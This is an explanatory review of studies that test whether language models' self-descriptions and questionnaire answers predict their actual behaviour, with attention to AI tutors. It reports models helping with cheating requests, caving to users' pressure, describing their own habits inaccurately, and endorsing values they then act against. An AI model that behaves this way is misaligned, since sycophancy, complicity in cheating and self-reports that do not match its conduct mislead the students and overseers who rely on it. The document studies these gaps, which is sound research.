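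A lost comparison doesn't necessarily mean the model broke the principle, because the original reply may have been better. When the researchers examined errors by models such as DeepSeek-V3, the most common were badly judged scaffolding (33%) and sidestepping what the student needed (26%). The models are no longer current. KMP-Bench also scores only the next reply. Its dialogues average about nine exchanges, but the tested model didn't write the earlier tutor turns and doesn't have to deal with the student's response.

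### Recognizing a good reply and giving one

*EduGuardBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to pairing a survey with a test of behavior. In one of its two parts, 14 models answered 2,636 questions in which they had to select every good reply a teacher could give in a described situation. The bad options were incompetent, offensive or lazy. A model got full credit for selecting exactly the right replies, half for missing some, and none if it included a bad one. Average scores ranged from .56 to .77. Models made errors most often on questions about emotional support (45%) and least often on those about planning for individual learners (24%).

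In the other part, the models wrote their own replies to 801 inappropriate requests from students. Some students asked for dangerous information, and others asked for help with cheating, such as a ghostwritten essay or answers during an exam. The prompt also gave the model a teacher's identity and a belief that seemed to justify helping. An AI judge coded whether the model helped with each request and, if it refused, whether it explained why in a way the student could learn from.

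Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on both parts. DeepSeek-V3 had the best selection score of the models that didn't reason before answering, but it gave in to far more of the inappropriate requests than Claude did. Jiang and colleagues also tested three sizes of Qwen3, a family of Chinese models, each with and without reasoning. In both versions, the middle size was the best of the three at selecting good replies but also the most likely to help with inappropriate requests. Models that were better at choosing good replies from a list were therefore not reliably better at giving them.

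This is only a rough test of whether survey answers predict behavior, because the survey questions are mainly about explaining, correcting and supporting, while the requests are about danger and dishonesty. A weak relation between the two is therefore unsurprising. Models went along with cheating requests most often. Each request was a single message, so a student who kept asking after a refusal might have succeeded more often.

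## A questionnaire written for language models and checked on 25 of them

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) matched survey questions to behavior more closely than EduGuardBench did. The 25 models answered questions about their general habits, such as adding disclaimers or declining borderline requests. People and AI judges then looked for related habits in the models' replies.

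It also tests a common excuse for poor predictions, that most earlier studies used questionnaires written for people. An item about enjoying parties means little when a program answers it. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) reports that human personality items are poorly suited to describing models, and that differences between models made up only 3% of the variance in scores across 244 models. If unsuitable items were the whole problem, a questionnaire about things models do should predict their behavior much better.

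### Three hundred questions about a model's habits

Contreras started with 12 habits that earlier research had found to vary between models, including agreeing too readily, refusing harmless requests and explaining more than the user wanted. For each habit, the model rated 20 statements from 1 to 5, about half worded so that agreeing indicated less of the habit. The statements described actions ("I tend to") rather than feelings. Another 60 items each described a situation and offered four possible responses, much like a situational judgment test.

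The 25 models came from 17 developers and included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered every item 30 times, in separate conversations.

Contreras then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose scores rise and fall together. Each group is called a factor, and an item's loading measures how closely it follows the factor. Of the 240 rating statements, Contreras kept only the 100 that had a loading of at least .40 on one factor and less than .30 on all the others. The 60 situations weren't part of this analysis.

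The result was five factors, and Contreras named each one after reading its statements. For each factor, the table paraphrases one of those statements and the statement that raters later used to judge the models' replies.

| Factor | Statements | Example | Effect of agreeing | What raters judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | Treats each exchange as one question and one answer | Lowers score | Reply fits the user's situation |
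| Deference | 26 | Suggests a better way when it sees one | Lowers score | Reply defers to the user |
| Guardedness | 16 | Would rather refuse too much than too little | Raises score | Reply holds back |
| Boldness | 10 | Takes creative risks | Raises score | Reply is original |
| Verbosity | 19 | Gives more background than the user asked for | Raises score | Reply gives more information than requested |

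Contreras chose five factors partly by judgment. The statistical rule that Contreras had planned to use suggested 19, many of them small and hard to interpret. The five factors reappeared almost unchanged when Contreras compared the first 15 runs with the last 15. They were less stable when one developer's models were left out, especially verbosity, which changed considerably without OpenAI's four models.

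### Very consistent answers

Cronbach's alpha is the usual measure of whether the items in a scale belong together. It applies the Spearman-Brown formula from earlier to questions instead of lessons, so it rises with the average correlation between items and with the number of items. For example, 29 items that correlate at .54 on average give an alpha of .97. All five factors had an alpha of at least .93, which most psychologists would consider excellent. The models' scores also hardly changed between the two sets of runs, with correlations of at least .965.

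But a scale can have a high alpha without measuring the habit it is named after. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models questionnaires and tasks designed for people. On a personality questionnaire, a tendency to choose one end of the scale regardless of the item's content accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people. When agreement raised the score on nearly every item, alpha ranged from .85 to .96. When half the items were reversed, it fell to around zero or below.

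This matters for Contreras because the published scoring key counts all the statements within a factor in the same direction. A model raises its responsiveness score by disagreeing with all 29 statements, including both that it follows instructions exactly as stated and that it treats them as a starting point. A model that disagrees with both may just be inclined to disagree.

Such an inclination would raise scores for responsiveness and deference and lower the other three. The three strongest correlations between factors fit this pattern: +.43 between responsiveness and deference, −.63 between responsiveness and boldness, and −.64 between deference and guardedness. But Contreras checked for a tendency to agree by comparing statements originally written in opposite directions, and found gaps of at most .22 points within any factor. So the high alphas don't show whether the scales measure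 five real habits.

### People and AI judges rate the replies

To observe the models' behavior, Contreras wrote 20 prompts, four for each factor, and collected five replies to each from every model, or 2,500 in all. In one prompt, a user plans to boil an expensive steak for an anniversary dinner. In others, a user asks when the Roman Empire fell or requests a thriller scene about getting a fake driver's license.

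Three AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the replies on all five factors, but no judge rated models from its own company. The 151 human raters, recruited online, gave 906 ratings to a sample of 300 replies, an average of 12 replies per model, compared with 100 for the judges.

The table compares the models' average scores. The reliability column shows how repeatable the average human ratings were, and the last column shows how well the models' self-ratings predicted those ratings.

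| Factor | Reliability of human ratings | Human ratings and AI judges | Self-ratings and human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .47 | .59 | .18 |
| Deference | .31 | .25 | −.10 |
| Guardedness | .62 | .63 | −.14 |
| Boldness | .50 | .55 | .10 |
| Verbosity | .31 | .53 | .40 |
| Average | | .51 | .09 |

People and AI judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of .51. The models' self-ratings correlated with the human ratings at only .09 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −.07 to .18. In the bet described earlier, a correlation of .09 wins 53% of the time. (A July 2026 version of the paper gave the average as −.01, because it scored some statements in the wrong direction.)

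Guardedness had the most reliable human ratings and the best agreement between people and judges, so the observers could evidently tell cautious models from less cautious ones. The models' descriptions of themselves didn't predict those ratings at all. Gemini 3.1 Flash had the highest self-reported guardedness score of the 25 models, at 4.67 out of 5, but the human raters found it the second least guarded.

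One possible reason is that models give answers that sound good, a tendency that *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) set out to measure. Another is that most of the prompts, such as one asking how crocodiles differ from alligators, gave the models little reason to be cautious. On the four prompts written to test caution, the correlation was +.35, compared with −.14 overall. That estimate is based on about seven human ratings per model, and its interval runs from −.05 to .62, but it suggests that the overall figure understates how well the questionnaire predicts caution when caution matters.

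### Correcting for unreliable ratings

Self-ratings seemed to predict human ratings reasonably well only for verbosity, with a correlation of .40. The true correlation may be higher, because the human ratings of verbosity were very unreliable.

To estimate reliability, Contreras randomly split each model's ratings into two halves, averaged each half, and correlated the two sets of averages across the 25 models. Contreras then used the Spearman-Brown formula to convert this correlation into the reliability of the full set, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. A final reliability of .31 means that the halves correlated at only about .18.

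As in the earlier example, noise in the ratings pulls the correlation toward zero. With a reliability of .31, real differences in verbosity account for only 31% of the variance in the averages. Even self-ratings that matched the models' true verbosity perfectly would correlate with these averages at only about .56, the square root of .31.

Correction for unreliability reverses this effect:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of self-ratings × reliability of human ratings)

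For verbosity, the self-ratings had a reliability of .994 between runs, so the denominator is √(.994 × .31), or about .56. Dividing .40 by .56 gives .71, so the observed correlation is about 71% of the highest these ratings could have shown. With a correlation of .71, someone betting would win the bet about 75% of the time, compared with 63% for .40.

The same correction makes little difference for the other four factors. Responsiveness rises to .26 and boldness to .14, while deference and guardedness both become −.18. Unreliable human ratings therefore can't explain why those four self-ratings predicted so little.

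The corrected correlation of .71 is quite uncertain. The observed correlation has a 95% interval that includes zero, and the correction magnifies any error in it. The reliability used in the correction is also an estimate. If the true reliability were .5, the corrected correlation would be .57, and if it were .2, it would be .90.

The correlation also depends heavily on one model. GPT-5.4 Nano's questionnaire answers rated it by far the least verbose of the 25, 3.7 standard deviations below the average, and human raters also found it terse. The standardized scores that Contreras published give a slightly lower correlation of .35, which falls to .11 without this model. When Contreras left out one developer at a time, the reported .40 fell to .20 at worst. The questionnaire may therefore have identified one unusually terse model without being much use for comparing the rest.

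Self-rated verbosity also didn't predict how many words the models wrote (.12). Many of the statements are about disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help, and a long reply can contain nothing unnecessary, so this isn't necessarily a failure. Human ratings of verbosity correlated at .44 with word count, so the raters were also judging more than length.

Compatibility may partly explain why verbosity did best. One verbosity statement is about giving more context than the user asked for, which is almost exactly what the raters judged. The responsiveness statements are mostly about following instructions, stopping after the answer and stating opinions, while the raters judged whether a reply fitted the user's situation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes questions about broad traits from questions about one specific behavior.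 Contreras's questionnaire replaced human traits with habits of language models, but most of those habits are still broad.

### Two kinds of question, two different rankings

Contreras compared the questionnaire's two formats before comparing the questionnaire with behavior. For each habit, the models rated statements and also chose among responses to situations. If both formats measured the same habit, a model that scored high on one should usually score high on the other. The average correlation was −.067, so the two formats ranked the models in unrelated ways.

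This is a problem for surveys of AI tutors, because the winner could depend on which format the researcher chooses. With an average of only five situations per habit, noise probably accounts for some of the disagreement. But a model may also respond differently when it describes itself than when it chooses an action. According to Google Research's *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs*, there is no guarantee that tendencies a model claims in a questionnaire will carry over to realistic conversations.

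Contreras used only the rating statements to predict the replies, so the study can't show whether the situations would have predicted them better. They might have, because in the study of human tutors by Thomas and colleagues, written answers to described situations predicted real sessions better than multiple-choice answers did.

### Self-ratings that agree with AI judges

On responsiveness, the models' self-ratings correlated at .53 with the AI judges' ratings but only .18 with the human judges' ratings. A researcher using only AI judges would have concluded that the questionnaire worked quite well for this factor.

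The judges rated more replies than the people did, so their averages were less noisy. That can't explain the whole difference, because correcting for the unreliability of the human ratings raises the correlation only from .18 to .26. The judges also weren't just rewarding longer or more enthusiastic replies, since the correlation between self-ratings and judges rose to .67 when Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks.

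Contreras suggests that post-training may give models a shared idea of how a helpful assistant sounds, which influences how they describe themselves and judge others. General ability could also contribute. The three Claude models rated themselves highest on responsiveness, and two smaller open models, Gemma 3 27B and Phi 4, rated themselves lowest. If AI judges favor the replies of stronger models more than people do, the same pattern could appear without a shared idea of helpfulness.

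The difference might also be chance. Suppose one underlying quality, true responsiveness, produced all three sets of scores. Each correlation would then be the product of how strongly that quality affects the two measures involved. Multiplying the correlation between self-ratings and judges by the one between judges and people gives .53 × .59, or about .31. This product includes the quality's effect on the judges' scores twice, and since that effect can't exceed 1, the correlation between self-ratings and people should be at least .31. The observed correlation is only .18, but with 25 models, the 95% interval for the difference includes zero, so one underlying quality could still explain the results.

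Comparing .53 with .18 more directly gives a p-value of .042, which wouldn't be significant after allowing for tests on all five factors. The July version reported much stronger evidence, a p-value of .007, before Contreras corrected the scoring. The finding is therefore a good reason to check AI judges against people when validating a survey, but it doesn't yet prove that judges and self-ratings share a bias.

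### From general habits to tutoring

The average of .09 is fairly precise, but the correlations for individual factors aren't. Their intervals extend about .35 to .45 on either side of the estimate, so the true correlation for responsiveness could be above .5 or below zero. The models also aren't fully independent, since several come from the same developers. Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of .40 would take about 50 models.

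The behavior samples came from only 20 prompts, none of which was a tutoring dialogue. Eighteen were single messages, and the other two included an earlier exchange that Contreras had written. Some could have come from a student, such as the request to explain the internet to a ten-year-old. But the right response to those is a direct explanation, which a tutor often has to withhold. No prompt included a user who asked again for an answer after getting a hint.

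Deference is probably the factor closest to what a tutor does when a student begs for the solution, but the study measured it worst. Its human ratings had a reliability of .31 and correlated at only .25 with the judges' ratings. All 25 models also rated themselves low on deference, between 1.01 and 1.98 out of 5. This resembles the earlier example, where all five models endorsed guided discovery, except that here the scores differed consistently between models. A deference score near the bottom of the scale is therefore weak evidence that a tutor will resist pressure.

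Verbosity is related to giving more help than necessary, as GPT-5.5 often did in TutorMoments. If the correlation of .40 holds up, a questionnaire might help identify tutors that explain too much. It would be less useful for detecting answer leakage, because a reply can give away the answer in a few words, such as "x is 5". Guardedness is even less relevant to leakage, because a model that refuses requests that seem dangerous may still finish a student's algebra.

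The study therefore gives a school little reason to rank AI tutors by how they describe their general habits, and Contreras advises against using the questionnaire to select models. Although the questions were written for language models instead of people, the models' answers still didn't predict their behavior. But the questions were much less specific than the decisions a tutor has to make, and the study leaves open whether narrower ones would work better, such as what the model would do when a ninth-grader asks for the answer a third time.

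## Personality and value questionnaires checked against tasks and advice

Contreras wrote new questions for language models, but many researchers still give models questionnaires designed for people. Several teams have compared the answers with what models do when they play a card game, respond to a user who disagrees, give advice or choose between actions. None of them tested tutoring, where a tutor should often avoid doing what would please the student.

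### Agreeable scores and giving in to a user

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 post-trained models. Six were small open models and six were large, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B. The models date from 2023 to spring 2025, so all are now old. Each filled in a questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and another on self-regulation. They answered every item 27 times, under slightly different system prompts and randomness settings.

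The models then did tasks adapted from psychology. To measure risk-taking, the researchers asked how many of 32 face-down cards a model would turn over if each good card earned points and a bad card lost points and ended the game. To measure bias, they had the model assign words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two social groups. They measured honesty in two ways, by comparing the model's confidence in its factual answers with its accuracy and with its confidence when asked again.

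The sycophancy task is the most relevant to tutoring. The model answered yes or no to a moral dilemma, then saw the dilemma again with a user arguing for the opposite answer. Its score was the share of dilemmas on which it switched its answer.

Research on people suggests the direction of the relation for most pairs of trait and task. For example, more agreeable people tend to go along with others more. Han and colleagues checked whether the models' scores followed the same pattern. About 24% of the relations were statistically significant, well above the roughly 5% expected by chance. But only 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance.

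A questionnaire isn't much use if nobody knows in advance whether a high score is a good sign. Across the small models, higher self-rated agreeableness was associated with less sycophancy, but across the large models it was associated with more. A school that avoided agreeable models to get a firm tutor would therefore have been wrong about the small ones.

The largest Qwen model did best, with relations that ran in the same direction as in humans in 23 of the 28 cases with a clear prediction (82%). If the cases were independent coin tosses, a result that good would occur less than once in 2,000 attempts, so luck probably doesn't explain the result, even though it was the best of 12 models. However, the cases aren't fully independent, because several use the same questionnaire answers. GPT-4o reached 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, but chance could explain both.

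A follow-up by Kocielnik and colleagues makes Qwen's result look less robust. They tested 11 models with questions about the specific behavior in each task instead of broad traits. Qwen's answers correlated with its behavior at .72 when the questions and tasks were in the same conversation, but at −.14 when they were in separate ones. For sycophancy, the average correlation across models fell from .47 to −.07. The models gave similar answers in both cases, but their behavior changed, apparently because earlier answers in the same conversation influenced it. The −.07 figure is the relevant one for schools, because a school would survey a model in one conversation and a student would use it in another.

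The main weakness of the original study is that it had little variation to analyze. Han and colleagues studied each model separately, so they tested whether it behaved differently when a new setting or system prompt had slightly changed its self-ratings. If a model's answers are stable, its self-ratings barely change. The scores could still have distinguished one model from another.

The sycophancy task also differs from tutoring. Its dilemmas have no agreed answer, so changing one's mind after hearing another view may be reasonable. The user objects only once and wants agreement rather than help. A student who begs for the value of x is asking the tutor to stop teaching, and may ask again.

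### Telling a model to be agreeable

Han and colleagues also tried to change the models' personalities by adding a persona to the prompt, such as a character who is "agreeable, supportive, compassionate." They then repeated the questionnaires and the sycophancy task to see whether behavior changed along with the answers.

They used logistic regression to see whether the results revealed which runs had included the persona. The coefficient was 3.95 for self-rated agreeableness and .03 for sycophancy. These aren't changes in the scores themselves, and 3.95 would be almost the whole length of a five-point scale. A coefficient β means that when a score is one standard deviation higher, the odds that the run included the persona are multiplied by

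e^β

Each standard deviation increase in self-rated agreeableness multiplies the odds that a run included the persona by e^3.95, or about 52. If a run with an average rating had a 50% chance, a run one standard deviation higher would have a 98% chance. For sycophancy, the multiplier is e^0.03, or about 1.03, so the chance would rise only from 50% to 51%.

The persona changed how the models described themselves far more than how often they gave in, though it may have had some effect on behavior. Han and colleagues wrote the persona in three styles. The sycophancy coefficients ranged from −.05 to .32, and at least one was statistically significant.

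Kocielnik and colleagues found something similar with a set of 30 more detailed personas. The personas mostly made the models' self-descriptions more consistent between conversations, but the correlation between those descriptions and sycophancy in a separate conversation was only .09. A company could describe its tutor as "patient and encouraging" in the system prompt, survey it to check that the prompt worked, and get the answers it hoped for even if the tutor gives in as easily as before.

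A more specific persona may work better. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that models behaved differently when given sentences describing someone who is comfortable disagreeing with others or who values group harmony. It cautions that these sentences nearly name the behavior it measured, so the models may have been following an instruction rather than expressing a personality. That distinction matters much less to a school than to a psychologist, because the school only needs the tutor to stop giving away answers. Detailed instructions also helped in TutorMoments.

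### Turning questionnaire items into requests for advice

Google Research built each test of behavior from a questionnaire item, so its tests corresponded more closely to the survey than Han and colleagues' did. Its framework, STAR, covers empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness.

The researchers started with 260 statements from established questionnaires. They dropped those that couldn't be rewritten as advice, such as one about sweating when anxious, and rewrote the remaining 155. For instance, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became advice that an upset person should try to see the other person's point of view.

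A language model then wrote 16 situations for each statement, in which a user has to choose between an action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. The user can either book impulsively or be cautious and wait.

Three people checked whether each situation was a real dilemma and whether the actions were clear evidence for and against the statement. The researchers kept only the 2,262 situations that all three approved. They also tested the checkers by secretly pairing 100 situations with the wrong statements, and the rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%. This is unusually strong evidence that the situations match their statements.

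Google Research tested 25 models released between 2024 and late 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1, the model Autenrieth surveyed. Each model wrote 20 replies to every situation, and an AI judge recorded which action each reply recommended. The judge's labels matched the researchers' own on all 100 replies checked.

To compare these recommendations with self-reports, the researchers also had the models rate their agreement with the statements. They used only situations in which fewer than 70% of human raters preferred the same action. Otherwise, a model that usually recommends seeing the other person's side could look inconsistent for not doing so when the other person was clearly wrong.

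All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers deliberately selected situations that divided people, so a cautious person might also choose the impulsive action in about half of them.

The other comparisons are more damaging to the questionnaires. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often didn't recommend the matching actions more than other models did. When a single model agreed more strongly with a statement, it didn't reliably recommend more actions that fit the statement, and for some traits it tended to recommend fewer. Google Research graphs these results without giving correlations, so it's hard to say how weak the relations were. Still, the results suggest that a survey item doesn't necessarily predict a model's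 recommendations, even when the test is derived from that item.

The same method could turn "students should find answers themselves" into 16 situations with students, but the format would miss part of what makes tutoring difficult. The users in STAR are undecided, so neither recommendation would obviously please them more, whereas a student begging for an answer has made clear which reply they want.

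STAR also told the models to recommend exactly one action in no more than two sentences, because they otherwise tended to endorse both actions. A tutor can fail by both guiding the student and giving the answer in the same reply, as GPT-4o did with 7 times 8, and a test that forces a choice between the two can't detect this. A model could also advise a student to keep trying, then solve the problem as soon as the student asks.

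### The distance between a value and an action

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) covered far more values and situations. Its framework, ValueActionLens, uses 56 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as equality, loyalty and social power. It places each value in 132 settings, which combine 12 countries with 11 topics such as work, religion and health. For every value in every setting, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, for a total of 14,784 actions.

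The seven models they tested date from 2023 to mid-2025 and include GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. In one task, a model stated how far it agreed with a value in a given setting. In a separate task, it chose between the two actions. Shen and colleagues used eight wordings of each task and averaged the results, scaling both so that 0 meant full agreement with the value and 1 meant full disagreement. The distance between statement and action is

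D = |v − a|

where v is the score for the statement and a is the score for the action. Suppose a model strongly endorses "choosing own goals," with a score of .1, but picks the action against it under six of the eight wordings, which gives .75. The distance is .65. To get a figure for one value in one country, the researchers average the distances over the 11 topics.

A model's statements and actions can score differently without contradicting each other. A model that agrees only mildly with a value might score .3 for its statement, but 0 for its actions because it chooses the matching action every time. The distance between the two scores would be .3.

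Shen and colleagues therefore also reduced each score to agree or disagree. On that measure, the statement and the action conflicted in 14% to 19% of cases, depending on the model. Their headline "alignment rates" look much worse, at .56 for GPT-4o-mini and .18 for GPT-3.5-turbo. These are F1 scores, which here count only rejections of a value:

F1 = 2 × (cases rejected in both tasks) / (rejections in statements + rejections in actions)

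Models agreed with most of the values, and F1 ignores all the cases in which they both endorsed a value and acted on it. This makes F1 a poor measure of overall consistency, but a low score can show that statements are a poor guide to actions even when the two rarely conflict. The published figures imply that GPT-4o-mini's statements and actions would have conflicted in about 29% of cases if they had been unrelated, but they conflicted in only 15%. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the expected rate was about 22% and the actual rate was about 19%, so its statements barely helped predict its actions.

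The direction of the conflict also varied by model. In 1,385 of GPT-3.5-turbo's 1,421 conflicts, it rejected a value but chose the action that expressed it. Claude Sonnet 4 usually did the reverse, endorsing a value and then choosing against it in 903 of 1,106 conflicts. The second kind is the worrying one for a school, because it would include a tutor that endorses guided discovery and then gives away answers.

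Some of the conflicts may come from how the researchers' model wrote the actions. In one example, a model rejected "social power" at work but chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and keep everyone to a schedule, which many people would call ordinary management. Similarly, someone can value loyalty and still criticize members of their religious group when they disagree.

ValueActionLens compared one kind of survey answer with another and never observed a model acting. Its "actions" are sentences such as "I make decisions for my team," and the model picks one of two. If even these two kinds of answer conflict, it is doubtful that a survey can predict how a model behaves in a long conversation with a student. But agreement between them wouldn't have shown that it can.

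### The gap in people and in models

People, like models, may have a gap between their values and their choices. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave both the same test in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They wrote 15,000 questions about 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. Each question offered four possible actions, and each action expressed one of Schwartz's ten broad values, such as benevolence, security or power.

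Ten models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, answered these questions and a standard 40-item questionnaire about values. The models came from American and Chinese companies. Fifty-five American participants took a shorter version, and the researchers used the answers of the 47 who paid enough attention.

For each of the ten values, Huang and colleagues compared the questionnaire score with how often people or models chose the matching action. The correlation was .41 for people and .32 for models, so both groups often chose actions that didn't match the values they rated highest.

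The difference between .41 and .32 means very little, because each correlation is based on only ten values. The usual 95% interval runs from about −.30 to .83 for people and from −.39 to .79 for models. Some of the gap in people is also noise, since they gave the same answer only 69% of the time when a question was repeated with its options in a different order.

The correlation for people is close to the averages of about .4 in the meta-analyses described earlier, but it measures something different. Those studies mostly tested whether people with stronger attitudes acted on them more than other people did. Huang and colleagues tested whether the values a group rated higher were also the ones it acted on most. Their result can't show whether a questionnaire would rank ten models or ten teachers correctly.

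It couldn't have ranked these models anyway, because their choices were almost identical. Every pair of models correlated at .99 or 1.00 across the ten values. Correlations between individual people ranged from −.79 to .98, but people's average choices correlated with the models' at .99.

This close agreement suggests that many choices depended less on values than on which option was most sensible. In one question, a separated parent is upset that their three-year-old will meet the father's new girlfriend without any discussion. One option is to insist on being consulted about all future plans, and another is to propose a meeting to revisit what the parents had agreed. The meeting would probably appeal to people with quite different values.

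A questionnaire about teaching could have the same problem, and models that make nearly identical choices from a list could still tutor very differently.

Huang and colleagues also report an exception to the weak effect of personas. They first asked four models to pick the action that best fit a given value, and the models did so 88.7% of the time. They then told the models to answer as a person who strongly held that value. Accuracy fell, but no model's average drop exceeded 3.9 percentage points. The researchers call this drop "role-play resistance," although the models still made the intended choice about 85% of the time or more when given a persona.

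The personas probably worked so well because each named a value and one of the four options expressed it. Han and colleagues' agreeable character had to settle a moral dilemma after a user disagreed, which its description didn't cover. A tutor's persona is more like that character. "You value independent thinking" doesn't specify what to write when a student has failed three times, and the tutor has no list of replies that includes a good hint.

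### One principle, several situations

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both from early 2025, about 23 general principles, each worded ten ways. They then gave the models specific cases and changed one detail at a time, such as the size of a payoff or the role of the person deciding.

For example, GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five was morally acceptable. In a self-driving car scenario, it chose to swerve away from five pedestrians when that meant hitting one other person, but not when it meant hitting two, although swerving would still have saved a net three lives.

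For each principle, the deviation is the absolute difference between how often a model endorsed it in general and how often it followed it in specific cases. Gu and colleagues found an average deviation of .37 for GPT-4.1 and .36 for Gemini. A model would have a deviation of .37 if, for example, it endorsed a principle under all ten wordings but followed it in 63% of cases. Deviations varied widely between principles. GPT-4.1's was 1, a complete reversal, on a principle about risk, and Gemini's was 0 on one about fairness.

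Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a neutral reply to 84% of the general questions, even though they called for a definite choice, so Gu and colleagues left it out of the comparison. It did make definite choices in many of the specific cases. A model's survey answers can therefore be too neutral to use even when it takes clear positions in specific cases.

The questions and cases don't always match well. One general question is whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner. In the matching case, the model chooses a partner while playing Peter or Kate. The general answer is a belief about people overall, so a different choice for Kate doesn't contradict it, though it may still reveal a stereotype because only the names and genders had changed. All the cases also end in a choice between two options, so the study, like ValueActionLens, compares different kinds of survey answer.

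Its method of changing one detail at a time is still useful for thinking about tutors. A model that endorses letting students find the answer may do so with a calm student but give the answer to one who is upset or has a test in ten minutes. Some of those changes would be good teaching. A deviation score doesn't distinguish sensible flexibility from giving in, so someone has to decide beforehand which details should change the tutor's reply. For example, a second request for the answer probably shouldn't change the reply if there is no new sign that the student is stuck.

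The model's own role may also matter. GPT-4.1 agreed that employees should earn according to their contribution. When a colleague who had contributed 5% less than others asked for equal bonuses, it attributed the request to self-interest. When the prompt put the model in that colleague's place, it explained the same request by saying that performance is hard to measure. Questionnaires about teaching often ask what tutors in general should do, so the model answers as an observer, whereas in a lesson it is the tutor.

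## Cases where a model's account of itself matched its behavior

Some studies have found a much closer match between what models report about themselves and what they do. In each study, part of the design helped the answers predict the behavior. Some of these designs would be easier than others to copy in a survey about teaching.

### The case for asking

People who defend questionnaires for language models acknowledge that some answers can be false. Gregory Serapio-García, a Cambridge researcher who helped develop a personality test for models, warns in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) that a chatbot can "tell you that it's very agreeable, but behave aggressively." He blames researchers who skip the basic checks that psychologists expect of any test. In St John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots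 mimic human traits*, he presents his team's method as a way to measure how well an evaluation predicts real behavior. On this view, a failed prediction discredits only that questionnaire, and developers could use one that passes to spot problems before release.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) write in *Looking Inward* that a model may have information about itself that nobody else has. If it does, asking the model about itself could save researchers some of the slow work of analyzing its internals, and could reveal how it would act in untested situations.

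Researchers can also infer a model's preferences from its choices. In *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o's forced choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny this preference if asked directly. Many small choices between teaching moves might similarly reveal a preference that a model wouldn't state.

### Personality prompts that changed both answers and writing

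The strongest correlation comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023). *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The researchers gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, of 300 and 44 items. For Meta's Llama 2 70B, scores on the two questionnaires were unrelated before post-training and correlated at about .8 after it. Coherent answers about personality therefore seem to depend on post-training.

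The researchers then wrote prompts that set one trait at one of nine levels, using adjectives such as "silent" and "talkative" and qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely." Combining five traits, nine levels and 50 short biographies gave 2,250 prompts. Four models, including GPT-4o, filled in the long questionnaire under each prompt. The models also wrote social media posts in separate requests with the same personality descriptions, and software that estimates personality from text rated the posts.

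Questionnaire scores correlated with the ratings of the posts at .67 on average, compared with .38 in earlier research on people. If you bet that the one with the higher questionnaire score in a random pair also had the higher rating, you would win about 73% of the time with a correlation of .67 and about 62% with .38.

But this bet compares two prompts given to the same model, so it can't help a school choose between two models. The comparison with people also favors the models, because nobody told the people to be extremely talkative, and extreme cases strengthen a correlation, as the sixth model did in the invented example of five tutors.

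The prompt may explain the whole result. The personality level it specified correlated with the personality visible in the posts at about .77 on average. It also correlated with the questionnaire scores at .80 or more for eleven of the twelve models tested this way. If the prompt were the only link between scores and posts, their correlation would be roughly the product of these two figures, or at least .62. The observed correlation of .67 is close to that, though the comparison is approximate because the figures cover different subsets of the prompts. The developer who wrote the prompt may therefore have learned little about the posts from the questionnaire.

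A researcher can easily give a teaching survey the same prompt as the tutor by putting the company's system prompt before every question. Autenrieth's survey of GPT-5.1 didn't do this. Surveying the model this way could help a developer discard a draft prompt that the model has plainly misunderstood.

A tutor's survey answers are less likely to show how it handles a student who pushes back. When a model writes a post as a talkative person, nothing in the task pushes it to be quiet. When a user argued with the models that Han and colleagues tested, a persona that had greatly changed their self-ratings barely affected how often they gave in. Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge that their posts were single replies and call for tests over several turns of dialogue.

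### Open questions that resemble the survey

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether utilities fitted to a model's forced choices also predict its answers to open-ended questions. One question was which single painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. They had already estimated the model's utility for each option, and they counted how often its open-ended answer was the option with the highest utility. The share rose with model size and exceeded 60% for the largest models.

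How impressive 60% is depends on the number of paintings to choose from, since guessing would be right half the time with two and a tenth of the time with ten. The measure is also strict, because choosing the second-best of ten paintings counts as a miss.

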